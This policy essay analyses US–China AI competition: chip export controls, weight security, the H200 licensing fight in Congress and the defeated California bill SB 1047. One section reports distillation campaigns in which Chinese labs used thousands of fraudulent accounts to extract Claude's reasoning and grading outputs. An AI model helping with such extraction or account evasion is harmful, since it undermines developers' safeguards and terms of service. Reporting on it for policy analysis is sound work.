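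Orders of up to 1,700 H100s went unreviewed and didn't count against a country's cap, whoever the buyer was. Thirty orders of the maximum size would total roughly 50,000 chips, which helps explain the concern about them. Anthropic acknowledged that a lower threshold would burden legitimate buyers and left the figure to the government committee that reviews end users. It also asked for more money for the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls.

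### One stolen file

Chip controls do not protect a model that already exists. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner pointed out that a thief who copied the weights would immediately gain the results of years of work and vast spending. He most feared that China would steal a system capable of doing AI research just as it became able to improve itself. China could then start its own rapid improvement, and America would lose its lead and any time set aside for safety. Anthropic said that the theft of even one frontier model "could significantly harm the entire export control regime".

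This is a little too strong, because a thief also needs chips to run the model. Answering questions with a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one, but running many copies of it as researchers might take a lot. So chip controls would still limit what China could do with the weights.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner was more worried about China getting training methods than model weights. He thought stealing GPT-4 wouldn't have helped China much. But he expected the methods American companies were developing to be worth a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in compute, while the chip controls raised China's costs by perhaps threefold. An engineer could explain many of these methods in an hour. If his estimates were even roughly right, the US government was working hardest to protect its advantage in chips, which was the smaller part of America's lead.

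Security measures such as checks on staff and restrictions on sharing slow research down. Aschenbrenner answered that the country would be better off moving at 90 per cent of full speed and keeping its lead than moving at full speed and having everything stolen. He recognised that companies wouldn't do this voluntarily, because one that slowed down by 10 per cent would lose ground to its American rivals while all of them shared the benefit, which is a good argument for a common rule. But his comparison assumes that thieves would take everything without the measures and nothing with them, and the real difference is surely smaller.

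Outside assessments found AI companies' security poor. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, put most of them at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale. It said that stopping the most capable governments would require level 5, which would take perhaps five years of research. RAND found that companies might be unable to stop such an attacker without government help, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). In April 2025, the consultancy Gladstone AI reported that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important intellectual property, including model weights, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

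Even Andreessen, who opposed most AI regulation, assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of American AI research and code. Some thefts were known, and in early 2024 the Justice Department announced the arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google. But if Chinese developers had been receiving the best American weights every night, it would be hard to explain why their models stayed months behind, and even harder to explain why they then went to so much trouble to query American models through fake accounts.

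Anthropic wanted the government to write security standards for the computers that train and run AI, and to develop encryption that protects weights even while a model is running. It also asked for faster security clearances for company staff. In 2025 it suggested that federal agencies use their purchasing to encourage stronger security. By June 2026 Amodei wanted the law to require companies developing advanced AI to have strong protection for their weights.

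### Copying a model without stealing it

Distillation is a problem for this whole plan because a Chinese developer only has to ask an American model questions and train its own model on the answers. The weights never leave the American company's computers, so even perfect security around them would not prevent it.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation attacks on its model Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers with large networks of accounts. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

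DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produced examples for teaching a model to reason. They also had Claude grade answers so that its grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. MiniMax mainly targeted Claude's ability to code and use software tools. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

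Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and a little over 150,000, or about 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, whose R1 had caused most of the alarm in Washington. These figures don't support the idea that DeepSeek owed its success mainly to Claude, though a small number of well-chosen exchanges can still be valuable. Anthropic said it had traced each campaign to a particular company with high confidence. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

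In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The US agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

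The agencies gave long lists of the models each company had used, but their dates for DeepSeek are odd. They say it distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but the list includes Claude 3.7, released that February, GPT-5, released in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September. DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 during 2025, which may explain some of this. It could have used only the older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, to train the original R1.

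Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). Anthropic and the three agencies agree that it is standard, and American companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) described the dispute as being over where theft ends and normal industry practice begins. The officials' defense is a fair answer to objections to distillation itself, but it doesn't address the fake accounts and violations of the terms of service. It is less clear whether those make distillation illegal. In May, Anthropic was still asking Congress to clarify that such campaigns are against the law.

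How much China gains from distillation is also disputed. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found developers using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on the outputs of American models. An earlier Reuters report, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers doing the same. These findings establish that the practice is widespread, but not how much worse Chinese models would be without it.

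Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a company needs advanced chips to distil on a large scale, and because Chinese progress, if it comes partly from copying, isn't proof that the controls have failed. Both points are reasonable, but Anthropic also says that distillation undermines the controls, and this matters more for policy. If a Chinese company can get a near-frontier model with less compute by copying, a given shortage of chips delays it less. The controls are therefore more valuable if American companies can also prevent distillation.

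The argument also risks becoming impossible to test, because supporters can credit the controls when Chinese models lag and blame smuggling, rented chips or distillation when they catch up. Anthropic was more definite in its 2026 paper, arguing that closing these loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If Washington closed them and Chinese models remained only a few months behind, that would count heavily against the chip argument.

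Weight security keeps much of its value despite distillation. Stolen weights give a thief the entire model immediately. A distiller still has to train its own model, and gets only an imperfect imitation of the abilities it thought to ask about. It also can't query a model it has no access to. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Theft is the main danger for a model restricted in this way. Distillation is probably the easier way to copy a model that millions of customers can use, and the only complete defence against it would be to stop selling access.

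### Who gains from the restrictions

Critics point out that the people making this case stand to profit from it. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies whose chip supply it wants to cut off. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described Amodei as preferring all-powerful AI owned by Americans to all-powerful AI owned by the Chinese. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis when he published it. The fund came to manage over $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University course material. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* said Altman's article had an undertone that the government should trust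 the industry to regulate itself.

Amodei answered the charge in his DeepSeek essay, writing that export controls were "not a way to duck the competition" because American companies would still have to build better models than Chinese ones. He thought many people had greatly exaggerated DeepSeek's threat to American leadership, which he would be unlikely to say if he were trying to frighten Washington into protecting his company. He also said that he wanted people in China to have the medical and scientific benefits of AI, and that the controls were meant to prevent their government from gaining military dominance. Anthropic can add that it gives up revenue by refusing to sell Claude to Chinese companies, including their subsidiaries abroad.

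None of this rules out self-interest, but some of the proposals would burden their proponents more than others. A law against distillation would protect Anthropic's product at almost no cost to the company, and limits on Chinese chip purchases would hold back its competitors. Compulsory weight security and a government power to block new models would cost Anthropic money and perhaps delay its releases, so its support for those is better evidence of sincerity. Nvidia has just as obvious an interest in the opposite conclusion, because it wants to keep selling to China.

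## The case for selling American chips to China

Nvidia argues from the same premise as Anthropic. "America must win the global AI competition," Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) then sets out three principles: that the country does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, that America should always get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than anyone else, and that open models are important to American innovation.

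Anthropic would not object to America getting the best chips first. Nvidia supports the opposite policy from Anthropic's, selling chips to China, because it wants the world to build on American technology and China is a large part of that world.

### How a ban could help Huawei

The argument depends on how hard it is to switch chips. Developers write their programs with the chip maker's own software, such as Nvidia's CUDA, so moving to another maker's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to switch. If Washington stops the sales, the company has to switch. Its engineers then spend their time improving Huawei's software, and its orders help pay for Huawei's next chip.

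In remarks prepared for a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December, Huang said restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei a protected Chinese market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). In May 2025 he valued the Chinese market at $50 billion and said export restrictions had strengthened Chinese companies and weakened American ones.

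David Sacks extended the argument to markets outside China. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* quotes him as not wanting to find in five years that "the Global South is running on Huawei Cloud Matrix + Deep Seek". (CloudMatrix links hundreds of Huawei chips to make up for the weakness of each.) Sacks said the Biden administration had assumed that China couldn't make enough chips to export, and had therefore seen no harm in burdening American sellers. CSIS agreed that this was a mistake, and expected Chinese chip makers to compete with American ones around the world before long.

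Huang draws a comparison with 5G mobile networks, where he says America made the mistake of ceding leadership to China. The comparison only partly supports his case. Huawei did use a large home market to become a supplier to much of the world, which is the pattern he fears. But America struggled in 5G because it had no large maker of the equipment to begin with. No American export ban was holding one back, and Beijing itself favoured Huawei at home.

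An American ban helps Huawei most if Huawei is short of customers. If it can already sell every AI chip it can make, a ban brings it no extra sales this year, and Chinese orders for Nvidia chips take none away. The projection Anthropic cited, in which Huawei makes 4 per cent as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026, suggests that Huawei is limited by production, and America restricts the machines that chip factories need. Nvidia could answer that guaranteed demand pays for new factories, so the harm from a ban would come later. That may be right, but then America would wait years for the benefit of selling, while Chinese buyers could use the chips at once.

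### Two ideas of winning

Whether that is a good trade depends on whether winning means building very powerful AI first or having the most users. If it means being first, any chip in a Chinese data centre hurts America's position, whoever made it. An Nvidia chip there helps America if the goal is to have the most users, because its buyer isn't Huawei's customer.

The two sides choose their analogies accordingly. In April 2026 Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, compared selling China the best AI chips to "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). The moon race had a finish line that only one country could reach first, whereas mobile network suppliers compete for the same customers for decades, and one that leaves a market may not get it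 back. Each comparison therefore assumes an answer to the question the two sides are arguing about.

Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, told Huang that the race was "not simply about market share or the next iteration of consumer products" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He talked about preserving American sovereignty and dominance for generations. That is a reason to care about the race, but it doesn't settle whether the race is commercial, since Huang thinks American dominance comes from having the most customers.

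The case for selling chips to China depends more on when very powerful AI will arrive than on Huawei's progress. If it takes 15 years, or if those behind in AI soon catch up with the leader, China has time to build its own chip industry, and Nvidia could permanently lose the customers it loses now. People who disagree about chip sales often disagree about this timing, though they tend to argue about Huawei.

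Even if market share is the right measure, selling chips to China isn't an obvious gain. The American stack has several layers, including chips and models, and Nvidia mostly sells chips. The bad outcome Sacks described combined Huawei's chips with DeepSeek's models. Selling Nvidia chips to DeepSeek might hold back Huawei, but it would also help DeepSeek make better models, which compete with American models for users in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Nvidia would gain from the sales at the expense of American model developers.

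The argument is much stronger for sales to other countries. When a data centre in Brazil buys Nvidia chips, Huawei loses a customer, and no Chinese developer gets the compute unless it rents some. A person can therefore want the world to run on the American stack without wanting to sell chips to Chinese companies. OpenAI asked for roughly this combination in March 2025, with looser rules for friendly countries and strict ones for China.

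### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration has acted on both ideas of winning. In April 2025 it blocked exports of the H20. In July it reversed that decision, and the same month its AI Action Plan called for denying advanced compute to adversaries. After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea that October, Trump said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, but not of Nvidia's most advanced line, Blackwell, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

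Hours later, members of the House introduced their version of the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers serve American customers before selling to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House's China committee, said the bill would "build sustained American AI dominance", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Export Controls Backed by House After Trump-Xi Talks* (2025). The administration had described the goal of its own AI plan in almost the same words.

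The bill challenged Nvidia's position on the grounds that advanced chips are scarce, so each one sold to China is one fewer for an American company. An S&P Global analysis cited by ABC News supports the claim of scarcity, finding that chip factories, advanced packaging and memory had all struggled to keep up with demand for AI. Huang replies that, on principle, America should come first and get the most. But a seller's principle is weaker than a legal duty, and Nvidia stood to "win big" if Congress dropped the bill, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2025).

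CSIS called the bill protectionist because export controls had been meant to keep the most advanced chips from China, not to reserve supplies for American buyers. That is a fair account of how the controls began, but the objection is weaker for anyone who thinks compute decides the race, because a lead depends on how much compute America has as well as how much China has.

Sacks led an effort to keep the measure out of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, and by November 2025 the White House's legislative office had joined in, according to Axios. Congress left the measure out. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would receive 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 is older than the Blackwell chips but far more powerful than the H20, whose sale to China Anthropic had wanted to ban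 nine months earlier.

The Commerce Department made this a rule in January 2026. Until then it had presumed it would refuse any application to export an H200 to China, but now it would judge each one separately. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) lists the conditions: a 25 per cent tariff, a 50 per cent cap on volume, third-party testing and checks on the customer. The cap meant that China could get at most half as many of these chips as American customers did. Nvidia pays the tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

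The cap partly addresses the objection about scarcity, but it still lets China buy up to a third of the two countries' combined purchases. That is a large share to sell to a rival if the aim is to be first, even for an older chip.

### What China did with the offer

The H200 decision tested Nvidia's argument, because Washington had opened the market Huang wanted to keep from Huawei, but Beijing then closed much of it. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue. The company said Chinese restrictions had prevented it from selling all the H200s its licences covered, and it took a charge of $0.4 billion, according to EconoTimes. Mills reports that the investment research firm Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market to fall from about 40 per cent in 2025 to about 8 per cent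 by the end of 2026, and Huawei's to reach about half.

Anthropic had predicted something close to this in July 2025, when it said the Communist Party would pursue self-reliance whatever America sold. Huawei did get a protected market, but in 2026 Beijing was protecting it from chips that Washington had approved for export.

Nvidia and its rival AMD reply that American restrictions made Beijing so determined. They say broad controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips while shutting American companies out of a large market. The argument has some merit. China's planners named high-end chips as a weakness in 2017, five years before the controls, but a government may list a weakness for years without making the effort to fix it. Mills attributes Huawei's rise both to American controls and to Beijing's deliberate preference for domestic suppliers. Nobody can observe what would have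 happened since 2022 without the controls, so the two causes can't be separated. But even if the controls did make Beijing more determined, the 2026 figures make it doubtful that selling chips now would reverse that.

They also suggest that Beijing will decide how dependent China becomes. Lawfare described China as having both approved and throttled imports of the chips Congress was debating. In late September 2026 the Chinese industry ministry reportedly asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies for their plans to buy the RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful Nvidia chip for workstations. By reviewing such plans, Beijing could let in enough foreign chips to relieve its developers' shortages and keep the rest of the market for Huawei. America would then have given up some of its advantage in compute without making China dependent on American chips.

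Sales this small can't do much to hold Huawei back, though Nvidia might say they can't do much harm either. Large sales could hold Huawei back, but they would also give Chinese developers much more compute. Nvidia doesn't seem to need the Chinese revenue to pay for its research, since its share price reached a record in October 2026, when it had hardly any revenue from China.

### The fight over the defence bill

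The H200 decision moved the argument to Congress. On 21 January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2. The bill would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to adversaries, much as it reviews arms sales. Lawfare reports that the White House's AI czar criticised the bill, but much of the pressure for it came from Trump's own party. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that June, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, defended export controls as a way to preserve America's technological, economic and security advantages.

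The Senate added the AI OVERWATCH Act to its defence bill in July. The act would give Congress more oversight of licences and write the limits on the most advanced chips into law, so that a president could no longer lift them alone.

Nvidia and AMD asked the White House and the Commerce Department to get these provisions removed or softened, according to a *Politico* report of 29 September that Mills summarises. A week earlier their chief executives had attended a state dinner for Xi in Washington. Before the visit, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, had written to ask Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations.

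In December, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. He worked partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he had long been a board member. Sources told CBS News that Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department grants the export licences. The $10.5 million was very little compared with the $50 billion market the companies hoped to sell into, and Teter's access to officials may have mattered more than the spending.

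Anthropic lobbied on the other side. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* that Anthropic supported several of the chip bills and in September left a large technology trade group because the group had tried to soften them.

### OpenAI goes quiet

OpenAI's position is harder to follow. In March 2025 it told the White House that it supported keeping China under "strict export controls". That October it asked the administration to loosen some export rules for the sake of AI safety testing. According to Stan, a federal framework it proposed in June 2026 had one line about strengthening export controls and didn't name China. The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published the same month has headings for safety, young users, education, jobs, deepfakes and energy, but none for China or export controls.

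On 20 October 2026 *Politico* reported that OpenAI had stopped pressing for strict limits on chip sales to China, citing congressional aides and lobbyists with direct knowledge of the company's position. Supporters of the chip measures had been counting on its help with the defence bill. An unnamed aide, quoted by Stan, said OpenAI had once backed their efforts but its position had become "a bit more fuzzy". An unnamed lobbyist said the company had seen "no appetite to challenge the president at this moment". At least the aide wanted OpenAI to do more.

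OpenAI also had commercial reasons to keep quiet. Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in the company in February 2026. In August it agreed to be the only chip supplier for a data centre that OpenAI will lease in Ohio, and to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase, Stan reports. OpenAI benefits when its Chinese competitors are short of chips, but as Nvidia's customer and partner it has a lot to lose by campaigning against Nvidia's sales.

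OpenAI soon broke its silence. By 13 November, Bloomberg was reporting that the company supported an effort in Congress to limit China's access to AI chips, according to *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026). OpenAI may never have changed its mind about the policy. Its public demands from 2025 to late 2026 are consistent with having favoured controls throughout but pressing for them only when the political risk in Washington was low, and by mid-November that risk had fallen sharply.

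### Where the bill stands in December 2026

Huang had just resigned after the disclosure of an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips. American intelligence officials reportedly suspected her of connections to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Huang told the Senate that he had never given her confidential information and had not believed she was a spy. He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China. According to EconoTimes, nobody had established as of 2 December that any chips had been diverted.

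He did make a more general concession to Scott: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia is promoting its own remedy, a monitoring system called Fleet Intelligence, and plans to cover more than 100,000 chips with it by working with data centre companies outside the United States. But Huang said no company could stop smuggling by itself.

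The administration had meanwhile tightened the rules on renting chips. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, companies need a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule is hard to reconcile with the American-stack argument. A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia is paying to use American technology, which is a small gain by Huang's measure, but the rule is meant to limit the computing power that China gets from such rentals. In late 2026 the government was restricting Chinese access to American chips abroad while still licensing sales of the H200 to China.

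Support for limits has grown in Congress. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, backed restrictions on chip shipments in November, according to EconoTimes' *Johnson Backs U.S. Curbs on Chip Sales to China Amid AI Rivalry* (2026). White House officials had given congressional staff comments on the proposed export measures in late October, The Information reports in *Nvidia's Next Headache*. A year earlier, they had tried to keep such measures out of the defence bill.

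By 3 December Congress had not settled what the final defence bill would contain. The proposals would give lawmakers more oversight of chip exports, require location trackers on some chips and restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace that Trump would have to accept almost anything in the bill because he wanted its military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65 per cent, and expected the White House to win concessions in return.

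## The campaign against California's SB 1047

Unlike chip exports, a state safety law doesn't affect China directly, so opponents of SB 1047 who cited China had to explain how rules for Californian companies would help Chinese ones. Several opponents raised China in the summer of 2024, though most said much more about startups, open models and the state's economy.

### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, and the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost over $100 million. It also covered anyone who trained such a model further with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Wiener's office said the covered models would be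 substantially more powerful than any in existence at the time, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for dangers. It had to publish the protocol but could leave out trade secrets and other sensitive details. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not release the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm. From 2026, the developer would also need an annual outside audit.

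California's attorney general would have enforced these duties through civil lawsuits. If a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model at the threshold, that meant up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations updating the compute thresholds.

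### Where China came in

Transformer reports that opponents of the bill used stopsb1047.com, a website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for, to urge Californians to contact their assembly members and to warn that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that this was "the worst time" for new burdens because Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up to the most advanced American AI models". The firm also warned that California might lose developers to other states and countries, "including China".

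The examples in the letter don't support that warning. The firm said Apple, HP and Tesla had moved their headquarters or built major facilities in places like Texas and North Carolina. A developer that moves from San Francisco to Austin is still American, so California loses jobs and tax revenue but China gains nothing. The firm also pointed out that Apple and Meta were withholding some AI products from the European Union. If they had done the same in California, they would have lost customers but kept the models.

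In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that a clear federal framework would "help the U.S. maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China" (OpenAI, 2024). He argued separately that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. He didn't suggest that they would go to China, so this argument has the same problem as Andreessen Horowitz's.

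The first argument compares SB 1047 with a federal law that didn't exist. The bills in Congress that Kwon said OpenAI supported would have backed the AI Safety Institute, computing power for researchers and AI education. SB 1047 also wouldn't have stopped Congress from going further, because under its text federal law would prevail wherever the two conflicted. Kwon's better argument was that federal agencies had the technical expertise to manage chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states would spread scarce talent more thinly by competing for it. That is a reason to prefer federal regulation, but it doesn't depend on competition with China.

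Other opponents spoke of American leadership without naming China. In June, ten signatories, mostly from free-market policy groups, wrote in the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) that the bill could "undermine America's global leadership in AI". The venture capital trade association NVCA (2024) used almost the same sentence in August. The coalition letter's detailed objections concerned compliance costs, legal liability, the $100 million threshold and open-source software.

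Members of Congress also said little about China. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that nobody yet had reliable tests for catastrophic risks, that the bill neglected existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what others did with the models. She thought this could hurt American competitiveness but didn't mention China.

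Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, then urged Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill if it reached him. The passages of their letter quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) repeat several of Lofgren's objections, including the risk to California's economy. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" in a separate statement. The parts quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) are about consumers, data, intellectual property, universities and entrepreneurs. Sunny Gandhi's *Setting the Record Straight*, written for Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, answers the objections in the letter and Pelosi's statement under separate headings. It never mentions China, which suggests that China wasn't prominent in either.

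The exception was a letter that Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) sent to the speaker of the state assembly on 19 August. (Anna Eshoo was another of the eight.) Near the end of a long letter about evidence, open models and federal authority, they said that the United States led China in AI but that the lead was "by no means guaranteed", so lawmakers should take great care not to damage innovation. That would be a reason for caution about almost any AI law, and they didn't estimate how much this one would slow anyone down.

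### What the China argument left out

The opponents could have made a better argument about China from their objection about open models. Under the bill, a company that published its weights would still have had to take reasonable care over versions that other people modified for less than $10 million, and removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that. Meta might have stopped publishing its best models as a result. Developers who wanted free models might then have turned to Chinese ones, and America would have lost market share, even if it kept its lead in capability. Meta made a similar argument to the White House about export controls in March 2025. But neither Andreessen Horowitz nor Lofgren connected open models with competition from China in their 2024 letters.

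They also ignored ways the bill might have protected the lead. Developers would have had to guard their models against "advanced persistent threats", meaning attackers with great expertise and resources, and report any theft of model weights within 72 hours. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic have both argued that America can't keep its lead without better weight security. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have had to identify any customer using enough compute to train a covered model, and renting chips has become one of the main ways around the export controls.

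Andreessen Horowitz listed the cybersecurity rules among the bill's "expensive and burdensome" obligations. Yet Andreessen himself believed that China was already downloading American AI research and code every night. If he was right, requiring companies to secure their models might have helped America's lead more than the testing rules hurt it.

The firm raised one important security concern, that competitors or "bad actors" could use California's public records law to obtain confidential information from the audits. The final bill exempted the audit reports and the safety protocols from that law.

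### The replies

Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI's letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill" and only argued that Congress should act instead, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He agreed that Congress should ideally act, but doubted that it ever would. His description of the letter was nearly right, since Kwon had objected to state officials enforcing rules on weapons of mass destruction but not to any of the safety duties. Silicon Republic reports that Wiener also claimed OpenAI had acknowledged the core provisions as "reasonable and implementable". That overstated the letter, in which Kwon said only that the company supported the intent behind some of those provisions.

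Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the threat of companies leaving a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. He had told Lofgren on 11 August, in a letter on the SafeSecureAI site, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that the same prediction about the state's data privacy law had proved false. Andreessen Horowitz thought that a state couldn't regulate conduct outside its borders, so developers could escape the bill by moving. Neither view supports the China argument much. A developer would gain nothing by moving if Wiener was right, unless it gave up its Californian customers, and if the firm was right, the developer could avoid the bill by moving to Texas, which wouldn't affect America's lead.

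If Wiener was right, the bill could still have reduced America's lead, because it would have applied to every leading American developer but not to Chinese developers that did no business in California. The size of the effect would have depended on how much compliance cost compared with training a model. Wiener said the bill only required large companies to carry out safety tests they had already promised the White House they would do. But those promises were voluntary, and the bill added audits, penalties and a duty not to release a dangerous model.

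Senator Scott Wiener also argued that testing would strengthen national security. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), published by his office, named two former defence officials who had endorsed the bill. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Andrew Weber had been assistant secretary of defence for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes (Payment Expert, 2024). Their support shows that people with long experience of national security disagreed with OpenAI about who should handle these risks, though it doesn't show how the bill would have affected America's lead over China.

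The bill had well-known supporters in AI too. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. KQED reported that Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops frontier models, also backed it. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote to Newsom and legislative leaders in support of it. They had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely, and they noted that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when a real bill was proposed.

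Anthropic's support was more cautious. It had asked for changes, and Wiener accepted several in August. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could sue over poor safety practices only if they had caused harm or posed an imminent threat, according to Government Technology. Wiener also dropped a planned agency and the perjury penalties for false safety certifications, which Andreessen Horowitz had attacked at length. On 21 August, the day of OpenAI's letter, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain of it. Amodei cares strongly about America's lead over China, so he presumably didn't think SB 1047 would put it at risk.

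### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation, but he was referring to the state's own industry and did not mention China or any other rival.

Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of risk. Small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, while a large model would face strict rules even when doing something basic. Taken at face value, that is an argument for a broader law, which the companies would have liked even less. He also disagreed with OpenAI's main argument for the veto it wanted. He rejected the claim that California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted",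 especially if Congress failed to act.

A veto message isn't a complete record of a governor's reasons. Newsom didn't mention open-source models either, although concern about them was one of the most common objections to the bill and probably influenced him. Opponents could also make their case in private. Lovely, a harsh critic of Andreessen Horowitz, reported in *Lies and deception* that the firm had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Andreessen had said in 2023 that mentioning China transformed his conversations in Washington, so the firm may well have raised China in Sacramento too. But when Andreessen publicly thanked Newsom, he praised the governor for siding with "California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute".

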